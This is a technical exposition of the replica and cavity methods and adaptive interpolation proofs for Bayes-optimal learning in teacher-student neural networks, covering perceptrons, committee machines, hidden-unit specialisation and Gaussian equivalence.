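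$$\mathbb E Z^s=\int\prod_{a=0}^{s}dw^a\,P(w^a)\;\bigg[\mathbb E_x\int dy\prod_{a=0}^{s}p\Big(y\,\Big|\,\frac{w^a\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\bigg]^n .$$

The bracket is the contribution of one example, and the examples are independent given the weights. In the matched setting, all $s+1$ copies enter the formula in the same way. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) uses the same construction for students with a wrong prior or likelihood, where copy 0 differs from the others.

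### Overlaps in place of weights

For given weight vectors, the bracket depends on the input only through the copies' pre-activations $h^a=w^a\cdot x/\sqrt d$. These are weighted sums of the same Gaussian coordinates, so they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

$$\mathbb E_x[h^ah^b]=\frac{w^a\cdot w^b}{d}=Q_{ab}.$$

The entries $Q_{ab}$, the overlaps, are the order parameters of the problem because the bracket depends on the $(s+1)d$ weights only through them. The inputs and weights have exchanged roles compared with the earlier derivation of the Gram matrix.

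To integrate over the overlaps, insert a delta function for each pair of copies and write it in Fourier form:

$$\delta\big(dQ_{ab}-w^a\cdot w^b\big)=\int\frac{d\hat Q_{ab}}{2\pi\mathrm i}\,\exp\!\big[-\hat Q_{ab}\,(dQ_{ab}-w^a\cdot w^b)\big],$$

where $\hat Q_{ab}$ runs along the imaginary axis. The product $w^a\cdot w^b$ is a sum over the $d$ coordinates, and the prior is a product over them. The weight integral therefore splits into $d$ identical integrals, each over only $s+1$ numbers. Up to factors that are negligible at large $d$,

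$$\mathbb EZ^s=\int dQ\,d\hat Q\;\exp\!\big\{d\,[\,S(Q,\hat Q)+\alpha\,U(Q)\,]\big\},$$

$$S=-\sum_{a\le b}\hat Q_{ab}Q_{ab}+\ln\int\prod_a dw_a\,P(w_a)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{a\le b}\hat Q_{ab}w_aw_b\Big),$$

$$U=\ln\int dy\int dh\;\mathcal N(h;0,Q)\prod_a p(y\mid h^a).$$

Here $P(w_a)$ is the prior of a single weight. The entropy term $S$ gives the prior probability that the copies have overlaps $Q$, when $\hat Q$ is set to its stationary value. The energy term $U$ gives the probability that copies with those overlaps produce the same label. A teacher with a fixed number of hidden units has a larger but still finite table of overlaps. If the width grows with $d$, the table also grows, and the calculation requires integrals over matrices.

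### The saddle point

The integral has $(s+1)(s+2)$ variables for any $d$, which means six for one student and twelve for two. Since the exponent is proportional to $d$, a stationary point of $S+\alpha U$ dominates the integral when $d$ is large. The number of variables does not grow with $n$, unlike in the earlier saddle-point approximation for a fixed dataset.

To find the stationary point for every $s$ and then continue to $s=0$, we have to guess the form of $Q$. The simplest guess is replica symmetry, in which all pairs of different copies, including pairs with the teacher, have the same overlap $q$. Each copy has overlap 1 with itself because the weights have mean square 1. The conjugate variables equal $\hat q$ off the diagonal and tend to zero on the diagonal as $s\to0$.

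Both terms then separate into independent copies. Gaussian variables with variance 1 and covariance $q$ have the form $h^a=\sqrt q\,v+\sqrt{1-q}\,u^a$, with $v$ common to all copies and $u^a$ independent. In the entropy term, the sum over pairs $\sum_{a<b}w_aw_b$ equals $\frac12(\sum_aw_a)^2-\frac12\sum_aw_a^2$. The identity $e^{\hat qA^2/2}=\mathbb E_z\,e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,zA}$, with $z$ standard Gaussian, replaces the square by a linear term. Define

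$$g(z)=\int dw\,P(w)\,e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,zw-\hat qw^2/2},\qquad G(y,v)=\mathbb E_u\,p\big(y\mid\sqrt q\,v+\sqrt{1-q}\,u\big).$$

The exponent, divided by $d$, becomes

$$\ln\mathbb E_z\,g^{s+1}+\alpha\ln\int dy\,\mathbb E_v\,G^{s+1}-\frac{s(s+1)}{2}\,q\hat q .$$

Now $s$ is an ordinary number, and nothing stops it from going to zero. Both logarithms vanish at $s=0$, because $\mathbb E_zg=1$ and $\int dy\,G=1$. Dividing by $s$ therefore leaves their derivatives:

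$$\Phi(q,\hat q)=\psi(\hat q)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\tfrac12q\hat q,\qquad\psi=\mathbb E_z[g\ln g],\qquad\Psi=\int dy\;\mathbb E_v[G\ln G].$$

The limiting free entropy is the value of $\Phi$ at a stationary point, specifically

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\max_{q}\,\min_{\hat q}\,\Phi(q,\hat q).$$

An integral over $d$ weights has become a search over two numbers.

### What the derivation leaves unproved

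The formula for the average logarithm is correct, but the calculation gives $\mathbb EZ^s$ only for positive integers $s$ and then assumes that the same expression holds near zero. The integer values do not justify this assumption, because adding $\sin(\pi s)$ to $\ln\mathbb EZ^s$ would leave them all unchanged but change the slope at $s=0$ by $\pi$. The derivation also takes $d\to\infty$ before $s\to0$, the opposite of the correct order. *Statistical mechanics of sparse generalization and model selection* (2009) describes this exchange as a standard feature of the method, since the saddle-point approximation depends on it. Physicists still accept these gaps. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) relies on such a calculation and calls the method "inherently non-rigorous".

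Replica symmetry is a further assumption, and it is false for some systems. One is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. Treating all copies alike in this model leads to a negative entropy, which is impossible for spins with a finite number of states (*Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, 2025). Parisi corrected this with a matrix $Q$ in which different pairs of copies can have different overlaps, and Talagrand later proved the resulting formula.

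In the matched setting, the Nishimori identity supports replica symmetry in two ways. First, it lets a single number $q$ describe both the student–teacher and the student–student overlaps, which are separate unknowns without matching. Second, it helps show that the overlap takes nearly the same value for nearly every dataset and pair of posterior samples, as replica symmetry requires. Barbier and Macris explain in *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017) that the Nishimori identities make it possible to deduce this from the fact that the free entropy hardly fluctuates.

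The deduction gives the student a small amount of extra data, a noisy measurement $\sqrt\eta\,w_j^0+z_j$ of every weight, with $\eta$ close to zero. The derivative of the average free entropy with respect to $\eta$ is then half the average overlap. The average free entropy is convex in $\eta$, so its slope never decreases. Since the slope also cannot exceed $1/2$, it can change abruptly at only a few values of $\eta$. Away from those values, a nearly constant free entropy implies a nearly constant slope, and the Nishimori identities then imply that the overlap fluctuates little. If $\eta$ goes to zero slowly as $d$ grows, the extra data do not change the limiting free entropy.

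*Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) states the usual conclusion that replica symmetry is always correct in matched teacher-student problems. There may be exceptions outside the models for which mathematicians have proved it, and *Evidence of Replica Symmetry Breaking under the Nishimori conditions in epidemic inference* (2025) reports one in a problem on graphs. This does not affect the single-layer network, where the overlap is proven to concentrate.

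### Two scalar estimation problems

The functions $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are themselves free entropies, each belonging to a problem with one unknown number.

In the first, the student estimates a single weight $w^0$, drawn from the prior, from the measurement $\sqrt{\hat q}\,w^0+z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The density of this measurement is $g$ times a standard Gaussian density, so $\psi$ is the average logarithm of $g$ over possible measurements. In the second, the student interprets one label $y$, whose pre-activation is $\sqrt q\,v+\sqrt{1-q}\,u$. The student knows $v$ but not $u$, and $G(y,v)$ is the density of the label given $v$.

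Setting the derivatives of $\Phi$ to zero links the two:

$$q=2\psi'(\hat q),\qquad\hat q=2\alpha\Psi'(q).$$

The first equation gives the posterior variance $1-q$ of a single weight after a measurement of strength $\hat q$. The second gives the total information that the $\alpha$ labels per weight provide when the student can already predict a fraction $q$ of the pre-activation's variance. A larger $q$ makes each label more informative, which raises $\hat q$, and this in turn raises $q$. A solution is a pair of values that satisfies both equations. There can be several solutions, and Zdeborová notes that the optimal error corresponds to the global maximum of the free entropy. In the perceptron with binary weights, the jump to perfect learning occurs where the free entropy of one solution rises above that of another.

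The overlap also gives the error on new inputs. The posterior mean's average square equals the average product of two copies' outputs, whose pre-activations have correlation $q$. Expanding $\sigma$ in its Hermite coefficients gives

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,\big(1-q^\ell\big).$$

For ReLU, the error is 0.341 without data and falls to 0.196 at an overlap of 0.5. This overlap removes half of the error from the linear part of $\sigma$ but only a quarter of the error from the quadratic part.

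### A linear teacher with Gaussian weights

Let $\sigma(z)=z$, and let the weights be standard Gaussian. All the integrals are then elementary:

$$\psi(\hat q)=\tfrac12\big[\hat q-\ln(1+\hat q)\big],\qquad\Psi(q)=-\tfrac12\ln\!\big[2\pi e\,(\Delta+1-q)\big].$$

Minimising over $\hat q$ leaves a function of the overlap alone,

$$\tfrac12\big[q+\ln(1-q)\big]-\tfrac\alpha2\ln\!\big[2\pi e\,(\Delta+1-q)\big].$$

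The first term is the change in entropy from requiring an overlap $q$. It is zero at $q=0$ and falls to minus infinity at $q=1$, because few weight vectors are close to any given one. The second term rises with $q$, because students close to the teacher fit the labels better. More examples increase the coefficient of the second term and move the maximum towards $q=1$.

For a linear teacher the error is $\varepsilon=1-q$, and the fixed-point equations are

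$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1+\hat q},\qquad\hat q=\frac{\alpha}{\Delta+\varepsilon}.$$

Eliminating $\hat q$ gives a quadratic equation,

$$\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\,(\Delta+\alpha-1)-\Delta=0,$$

whose positive root is the Bayes-optimal error. With $\Delta=0.1$, the error is about 0.574 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.084 at $\alpha=2$. In the second case, $\hat q\approx10.8$. The labels therefore tell the student as much about each weight as a direct measurement with noise variance $1/10.8\approx0.09$. As the noise vanishes, the root becomes $1-\alpha$ for $\alpha<1$ and zero for $\alpha\ge1$, in agreement with the error of $1-n/d$ found earlier for linear networks with exact labels.

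The information in one more label is $\frac12\ln(1+\varepsilon/\Delta)$, which equals the upper bound from the first section because the student's uncertainty is Gaussian here. The label provides about 1.4 bits at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.4 bits at $\alpha=2$.

Ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus a penalty $\tau|w|^2$, provides an independent check. The posterior mean is the ridge solution with $\tau=\Delta$, and random matrix theory gives the ridge error for any $\tau$. This error is $\Delta m-\tau(\tau-\Delta)\,m'(\tau)$, where $m(\tau)$ is the positive solution of $\tau m^2+(\tau+\alpha-1)\,m=1$. At $\tau=\Delta$ the second term is zero, and $\varepsilon=\Delta m$ satisfies the same quadratic equation as before. The following values are for $\Delta=0.1$.

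| $n/d$ | Penalty 0.1 (optimal) | Penalty approaching 0 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.600 | 0.685 |
| 1 | 0.270 | diverges | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.228 |

With a vanishing penalty, the error is close to optimal at $n=d/2$ and at $n=2d$ but diverges at $n=d$. At $n=d$, the regression has just enough weights to fit every label, including the noise, and some combinations of weights become very large. The posterior mean avoids this because the prior makes such large weights improbable.

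Ridge regression stops being optimal if the weights are not Gaussian. Suppose they are $+1$ or $-1$, and keep everything else the same. The equation for $\hat q$ does not change, but the first scalar problem becomes the estimation of a sign, with error

$$\varepsilon=1-\mathbb E_z\tanh\!\big(\hat q+\sqrt{\hat q}\,z\big).$$

At $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the solution is about 0.00001. Ridge regression still has an error of 0.084 on this teacher, because its average error depends only on the mean and variance of the weights.

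### The cavity method

A second derivation compares a large system with the same system minus one element, which leaves a gap that physicists call a cavity. This derivation needs no copies and no limit $s\to0$. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro published it in 1986 in *SK model: The replica solution without replicas*.

For the linear teacher, the argument needs only linear algebra. Add one weight $w_*$ to a problem that already has $d$ weights, and let $a_\mu=x_{\mu*}/\sqrt d$ be the new input coordinates, divided by $\sqrt d$. After we average over the old weights, the labels have mean $w_*a$ and covariance $C+\Delta I$, where $C$ is the Gram matrix of the old coordinates. The data therefore determine $w_*$ with precision (one over the variance)

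$$a^\top(C+\Delta I)^{-1}a\;\approx\;\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\,(C+\Delta I)^{-1}.$$

The approximation holds at large $d$ because the entries of $a$ are independent of $C$ and have variance $1/d$.

Each diagonal entry of an inverse covariance matrix is one over the variance of that variable given all the others. Here it is the variance of one label given the other $n-1$ labels. That variance is $\Delta+\varepsilon$: the label noise plus the error in predicting an example outside the training set. The trace has $n$ such entries, so the precision is $\alpha/(\Delta+\varepsilon)$. The prior adds a precision of 1, and the posterior variance of $w_*$ is

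$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha/(\Delta+\varepsilon)}.$$

The new weight has the same statistics as every other weight, so its posterior variance must also equal $\varepsilon$, which gives the same quadratic equation as before.

For a nonlinear $\sigma$, we can derive the two scalar problems by leaving out one example and then one weight. Under the posterior for the other examples, the left-out example's pre-activation is approximately Gaussian with variance $1-q$, and its mean varies between inputs with variance $q$, which gives the second scalar problem. Adding back the left-out weight shifts each training pre-activation by only about $1/\sqrt d$. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order in this shift shows that the $n$ labels together act like one Gaussian measurement of that weight, which is the first scalar problem.

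The cavity method replaces the assumption about the matrix $Q$ with the assumption that different weights are nearly uncorrelated under the posterior. *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026) treats the replica and cavity methods as views of the same structure for systems on sparse graphs. The cavity argument is often shorter, and *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) uses it to rederive several known results, on the grounds that long replica calculations can hide the underlying physics. The cavity method's assumption about correlations still needs a proof in nonlinear problems.

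### The proof for single-layer networks

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the formula in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Earlier proofs covered only the linear case with Gaussian noise. The theorem gives the limiting free entropy as $\max_q\min_{\hat q}\Phi$ for a broad class of single-layer teachers. It covers any inputs, Gaussian or not, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero, variance 1 and bounded third moments. The prior must have a finite third moment, and the activation function may have jumps as long as it is continuous almost everywhere. Continuous-valued outputs require some label noise, however little, because without it the density of the labels can become infinite and the free entropy may have no finite limit.

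The maximising $q$ determines the optimal error whenever it is unique, which holds for all but at most countably many values of $\alpha$. If all moments of the prior are finite, the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher also converges to this $q$, up to sign. The qualification about sign is needed when $\sigma$ is even, because $w^0$ and $-w^0$ then give the same outputs.

The proof never uses a fractional number of copies. It starts from the scalar problems, whose free entropies are known, and connects them to the network through a family of intermediate problems with a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1. In the intermediate problem, the student receives labels with pre-activations

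$$\sqrt{1-t}\;\frac{w^0\cdot x_\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{R(t)}\,V_\mu+\sqrt{t-R(t)}\,U_\mu ,$$

where $V_\mu$ and $U_\mu$ are standard Gaussian and the student knows only $V_\mu$. It also receives a measurement $\sqrt{\hat R(t)}\,w_j^0+z_j$ of every weight. Both $R$ and $\hat R$ start at zero and grow at rates $q(t)$ and $\hat q(t)$, which the mathematician is free to choose. At $t=0$ the student has only the original data. At $t=1$ the inputs have disappeared, and the problem consists of $n$ copies of the label problem and $d$ copies of the weight problem.

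The free entropy of the original problem is its value at $t=1$ minus the total change along the path. The rate of change consists of a simple expression in $q(t)$ and $\hat q(t)$, plus a remainder proportional to the average of a product. One factor of the product is the difference between the actual overlap and $q(t)$. An interpolation method that Guerra and Toninelli had developed for spin glasses fixes the path in advance, so the remainder generally survives. Barbier and Macris adapt the path instead, originally in many small steps, each with its own parameters. They set $q(t)$ equal to the average overlap at that point of the path. Since the overlap hardly fluctuates in the matched setting, the remainder then vanishes at large $d$, which leaves

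$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z\;\approx\;\psi\!\Big(\int_0^1\hat q\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi\!\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac12\int_0^1q\,\hat q\,dt .$$

Only $\hat q(t)$ remains to be chosen, and choosing it in two ways completes the proof. If $\hat q(t)$ is constant, the right side is $\Phi$ evaluated at that constant and at the average of $q(t)$, so it is at least the minimum of $\Phi$ over $q$. The best constant gives the lower bound $\max_{\hat q}\min_q\Phi$. If instead $\hat q(t)=2\alpha\Psi'(q(t))$ at every $t$, the convexity of $\psi$ and $\Psi$ gives the same expression as an upper bound. This expression equals $\max_q\min_{\hat q}\Phi$, the replica result.

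Both bounds depend on the Nishimori identities, so the theorem does not cover students with wrong assumptions. Other proofs cover some of these students. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020), for example, proves a replica formula for those that minimise a convex loss. Adaptive interpolation also works best when every variable interacts weakly with all the others, as the weights do here. For problems on sparse graphs, where each variable interacts with only a few others, complete proofs are scarce and much more complicated, according to *The adaptive interpolation method for proving replica formulas* (2019).

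## What can be learned about a teacher with few hidden units?

The committee machine is the classic example of a teacher with a few hidden units. Its label is a majority vote,

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big],$$

and $k$ stays fixed while $d$ grows and $n=\alpha d$. The replica calculation for a single-layer teacher carries over with one change. Each copy of the student now has $k$ pre-activations per input, so the overlap $q$ between student and teacher becomes a $k\times k$ matrix with entries

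$$Q_{ij}=\frac{w_i^0\cdot w_j}{d}.$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ compares teacher unit $i$ with student unit $j$. The limiting free entropy is the value of $\psi(\hat q)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac12\operatorname{tr}(q\hat q)$ at a stationary point, where $q$ and $\hat q$ are $k\times k$ matrices. The two scalar estimation problems now each have $k$ unknowns. The student estimates the $k$ weights attached to a single input coordinate in the first problem, and the $k$ pre-activations that a label depends on in the second.

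Aubin and colleagues extended the adaptive interpolation proof to this formula. Their conference paper states the theorem without reservation, but the longer version adds an unproved technical assumption, which they need to show that the overlap matrix hardly fluctuates.

### Why scarce data make the units look alike

Renumbering the hidden units does not change the committee's output. The posterior therefore gives the same probability to all $k!$ orderings of a student's units, so the posterior average of $Q_{ij}$, the overlap between teacher unit $i$ and student unit $j$, cannot depend on $j$. If nearly all posterior samples also have the same overlaps with the teacher, each sample's overlap matrix must have equal entries along every row. The teacher's units are statistically alike, so all $k^2$ entries are equal. This happens when data are scarce, and each student unit then resembles every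 teacher unit to the same small degree.

With more data, the posterior can split into $k!$ separate regions, one for each ordering of the hidden units. Within a region, a student unit can align with one particular teacher unit, which is called specialisation. Averaged over all regions, the overlaps between student and teacher units are still equal, so the theory describes a single region. An arbitrarily weak hint about the teacher's weights is enough to select one. The optimal prediction doesn't require this hint, because it averages outputs, and all orderings give the same output.

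Aubin and colleagues look for solutions in which the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix are $q_d+q_a/k$ and all the others are $q_a/k$. With suitable normalisation, the sum of the student's $k$ weight vectors has overlap $q_d+q_a$ with the teacher's sum, and differences between the student's weight vectors have overlap $q_d$ with the corresponding differences for the teacher. If $q_d=0$, the student may estimate the sum very well but has no information about how it divides among the units.

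### Two hidden units

For $k=2$, Aubin and colleagues set $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, so the label is 0 when the two units disagree. It is then simply the average of the two signs, which gives the error a closed form. They measure error as half the mean square error of the posterior mean, and this equals

$$\frac14-\frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\arcsin Q_{11}+\arcsin Q_{12}\big).$$

Write $q_+=q_d+q_a$ for the overlap of the sum $w_1+w_2$ and $q_-=q_d$ for the overlap of the difference $w_1-w_2$. For Gaussian weights the fixed-point equations are

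$$q_\pm=\frac{\hat q_\pm}{1+\hat q_\pm},\qquad \hat q_\pm=2\alpha\,\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial q_\pm}.$$

Swapping the units reverses the sign of $w_1-w_2$ and leaves every label unchanged. A student with no information about this difference therefore cannot infer its direction from a label, and $q_-=0$ always solves the equations. For small $q_-$, $\hat q_-\approx\alpha c\,q_-$, where $c$ depends on how accurately the student estimates the sum $w_1+w_2$. If $\alpha c<1$, iterating the equations shrinks any small overlap to zero. If $\alpha c>1$, the overlap grows, because even a rough estimate of the difference makes further labels informative about it.

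Aubin and colleagues find the transition at $\alpha\approx2.04$. Solving the equations at that point gives $q_+\approx0.71$ and an error of about 0.13. The transition is continuous. The diagonal and off-diagonal entries separate gradually from a common value, and the error then falls quickly.

| What the student knows ($k=2$) | $Q_{11}$ | $Q_{12}$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
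| Gaussian weights, $n=2.04\,d$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| The sum exactly, nothing about the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Both weight vectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without specialisation, the error cannot fall below $1/12\approx0.083$, however many examples the student has. Aubin and colleagues checked the theory by running a message-passing algorithm on ten random problems with $d=10{,}000$, and the algorithm's average error and overlaps closely matched the predictions.

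With binary weights, by contrast, the Bayes-optimal error has a single transition, a jump to zero at $\alpha\approx1.54$, where the zero-error solution starts to have the highest free entropy. The optimal student therefore never passes through a partly specialised stage. That stage does appear when the equations are iterated from an uninformed start, with specialisation beginning continuously at $\alpha\approx1.58$ and the error jumping to zero at $\alpha\approx1.99$.

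Specialisation also requires nonlinear hidden units. With linear units and equal readout weights, no amount of data reveals more than the sum of the weight vectors.

### Many hidden units, but far fewer than inputs

The equations become harder to solve numerically as $k$ grows, because their integrals have at least $k$ dimensions. They simplify again when $k$ is large but still much smaller than $d$. Aubin and colleagues study this regime for the committee machine by taking $d\to\infty$ first and then $k\to\infty$. When $n$ is much smaller than $kd$, the solution has $q_d=0$, and the student learns only the sum of the weight vectors. Specialisation needs a number of examples comparable to the number of weights, $kd$, so the relevant ratio is $\tilde\alpha=n/(kd)$.

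Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, extended this calculation to generic activation functions and to real-valued as well as binary labels. Their derivation uses the replica method. In the matched setting, with Gaussian weights, equal readout weights and real-valued labels, their equations take a compact form in terms of the Hermite coefficients of $\sigma$:

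$$\varepsilon(q_d)=\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\big(1-q_d^{\,\ell}\big),\qquad \frac{q_d}{1-q_d}=\frac{\tilde\alpha}{\Delta+\varepsilon(q_d)}\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{(\ell-1)!}\,q_d^{\,\ell-1}.$$

The linear part of $\sigma$ contributes no error, because it depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, which the student already estimates almost perfectly. The student has to specialise to learn the rest.

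For small $q_d$, the quadratic coefficient $\mu_2$ decides what happens. If $\mu_2\ne0$, the right side of the second equation is proportional to $q_d$, and the unspecialised solution becomes unstable at

$$\tilde\alpha_c=\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon(0)}{\mu_2^2}.$$

For ReLU without label noise, this gives $\tilde\alpha_c=(\pi-2)/2\approx0.57$. The error stays at 0.091 up to that point, then decreases continuously to about 0.03 just before $n=kd$, where it drops to zero. An odd activation function has $\mu_2=0$, so the right side starts at order $q_d^2$ or higher. A small overlap then always shrinks back to zero, and specialisation can only begin with a jump. For the error function $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, the noiseless error is 0.015 up to $n=kd$ and zero beyond it. The error is already small before specialisation because this activation is close to linear.

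The committee machine with many units also has an odd activation. Aubin and colleagues find that a specialised solution appears at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.17$ and becomes optimal at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.65$. Before it becomes optimal, the error levels off at about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The error then jumps down and decays roughly as $1.25/\tilde\alpha$. The threshold is much higher than for noiseless real-valued labels because each of those gives an exact equation, while a binary label carries at most one bit.

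Earlier work found the same contrast between activation functions for students trained at high temperature, meaning that they tolerate large training errors. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) found that networks with sigmoidal units specialise continuously for $k=2$ but discontinuously for $k\ge3$, while large ReLU networks specialise continuously. In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) extended the ReLU result to any temperature $1/\beta$. Their threshold, $2\pi/\beta+(\pi-2)/2$, is the formula for $\tilde\alpha_c$ above with $1/\beta$ in place of the noise variance, even though their teacher adds no noise.

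### Trained students instead of the posterior mean

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues mainly study trained networks. Their student is a single draw from the distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{-\beta\Big[\tfrac12\sum_\mu\big(y_\mu-f_W(x_\mu)\big)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|^2\Big]\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This is the posterior if $\beta=1/\Delta$ and $\beta\lambda=1$. Other values correspond to a student with the wrong noise level or prior, and $\beta\to\infty$ describes a network that minimises the penalised training error. Even with the right values, one draw has twice the clean error of the posterior mean.

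With wrong values, the theory has to track the student–student and student–teacher overlaps separately. This allows a type of solution that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call memorisation, in which the units of independently sampled students align with one another but not with the teacher's units. The Nishimori identity rules out such solutions in the matched setting. For a quadratic activation with $k=10$, $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, only the unspecialised solution exists up to $\tilde\alpha\approx0.7$. Memorising and specialised solutions both appear at that value, and the specialised one has the highest free entropy from there upwards.

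For $\beta=10$, the theory predicts a continuous transition for ReLU and a discontinuous one for the error function. In the limit $\beta\to\infty$ with $\lambda=0.01$, both transitions are discontinuous and lead from memorisation to specialisation. Afanah and Rosenow, in contrast, find a continuous ReLU transition even at zero temperature, probably because they fix the length of every student weight vector at the teacher's value, whereas weight decay lets the lengths vary. Both calculations assume replica symmetry without establishing that it holds at low temperature.

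To test the theory, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained networks with $k=10$ and $d=500$ by Langevin dynamics (noisy gradient descent) to sample the distribution above. They averaged over 500 samples for a single dataset and measured errors on 1,000 test inputs. At every ratio they tried, runs started from random weights or near the teacher agreed well with one of the theory's solutions, though not always the one with the highest free entropy. Beyond the predicted transition, runs from random weights stayed unspecialised for a while, which is a sampling problem.

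Plain gradient descent from random weights matched the memorising solution below the transition. It reached the specialised solution only at $\tilde\alpha\approx2.3$ for ReLU and 2.5 for the error function, although the optimal noiseless error is already zero at $\tilde\alpha=1$. So the theory predicted the error of the trained networks well, but not the sample size at which they would specialise.

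Some runs that started from the teacher's weights plus noise of standard deviation 0.7 had errors below the Bayes-optimal value. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the starting point and to runs too short to reach equilibrium. These low errors do not contradict the optimality of the posterior mean, which covers only methods that learn about the teacher from the data, because these runs also used the teacher's weights.

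Choosing the weight decay strength $\lambda$ well brings a trained network much closer to the optimum, but no single $\lambda$ is close to optimal at all sample sizes. For the error function with noise variance $10^{-4}$, strong weight decay is best at small sample sizes, because it prevents memorisation and gives nearly the Bayes-optimal error. Once the optimal student specialises, the best $\lambda$ drops abruptly to a value small enough to let the network align with the teacher but large enough to avoid memorisation.

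### Only k directions matter

Past the transition, the committee machine and its generalisations learn features in the sense that individual student units recover individual teacher units. This reduces the nonlinear part of the error. Infinitely wide networks with the usual output scaling and a fixed number of examples do not learn features in this sense.

These functions are still special because, however large $d$ is, the teacher's output depends on the input only through $k$ weighted sums. Given the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors, a student could discard the other $d-k$ directions and solve a regression problem in $k$ dimensions. With $k=10$ and $d=500$, 490 of the 500 directions do not affect the label. The theory also relies on this structure, since the overlap matrix stays finite only because $k$ does not grow with $d$. The large-$k$ limit is taken after the large-$d$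 limit.

How far the results extend to wider networks depends again on the quadratic part of $\sigma$. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared their optimal errors with the formula of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues for $k$ proportional to $d$. For two activation functions with $\mu_2=0$, the two theories agreed at every sample size and every ratio $k/d$ they tried. For a third function, with $\mu_2\ne0$, the theories agreed closely at $k/d=1/50$ but differed at larger ratios unless $\tilde\alpha$ was large. In a narrow network, the matrix $\sum_iv_iw_iw_i^\top$ that determines the quadratic part has rank far below $d$. When $k$ is comparable to $d$, the rank is also comparable to $d$, and a student can learn about the matrix without identifying any single hidden unit.

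## Why is linear regression optimal when samples are only proportional to the input dimension?

When $k$ and $n$ are both proportional to $d$, the examples are too few to determine a two-layer teacher's weights, but they can determine the $d$ coefficients of its linear part fairly well. To separate the linear part from the rest, assume that $\sigma$ averages to zero under Gaussian input ($\mu_0=0$) and that the student must also learn the readout weights, which have a standard Gaussian prior. The Hermite expansion then gives

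$$f(x)=\mu_1\,\frac{\beta\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+g(x),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^k v_iw_i,$$

where $g$ contains the quadratic and higher terms. The entries of $\beta$ are nearly standard Gaussian. The linear part therefore has variance $A=\mu_1^2$, and the nonlinear part has variance $B=\sum_{\ell\ge2}\mu_\ell^2/\ell!$.

Gaussian equivalence is the statement that, with $n$ of order $d$, we can replace $g$ by independent Gaussian noise:

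$$y_\mu\;\approx\;\sqrt A\,\frac{\beta\cdot x_\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{B+\Delta}\;\xi_\mu .$$

The function $g$ is deterministic once the teacher is fixed, and anyone who knew the teacher's weights could compute it exactly. It acts as noise only because the student has too few examples to learn anything about it.

### Why the nonlinear part looks like noise

Suppose the student somehow knew $g$ at one input $x$. How much would that reveal about $g$ at another input $x'$? Averaged over teachers, and for inputs of typical length, the covariance between the two values is

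$$\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,r^\ell,\qquad r=\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}.$$

Independent Gaussian inputs are nearly orthogonal, with $r$ of order $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=500$, $r$ is typically about 0.045, so $r^2$ is about 0.002 and $r^3$ about 0.0001.

Small covariances can still matter if there are many of them. A symmetric $n\times n$ matrix of random entries of size $s$ has eigenvalues of order $s\sqrt n$. For the linear part, $s$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ and the eigenvalues are of order $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the information from different examples adds up. For the part of degree $\ell$, they are of order $\sqrt{n/d^\ell}$, which vanishes for every $\ell\ge2$ when $n$ is proportional to $d$. The covariance matrix of $g$ is then effectively $B$ times the identity, as it would be for independent noise. The one exception is that $r^2$ is never negative, so its average of $1/d$ adds up. This average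 corresponds to a constant shift of all the labels, but the variance of the shift is only $\mu_2^2/(2d)$, too small to affect the error.

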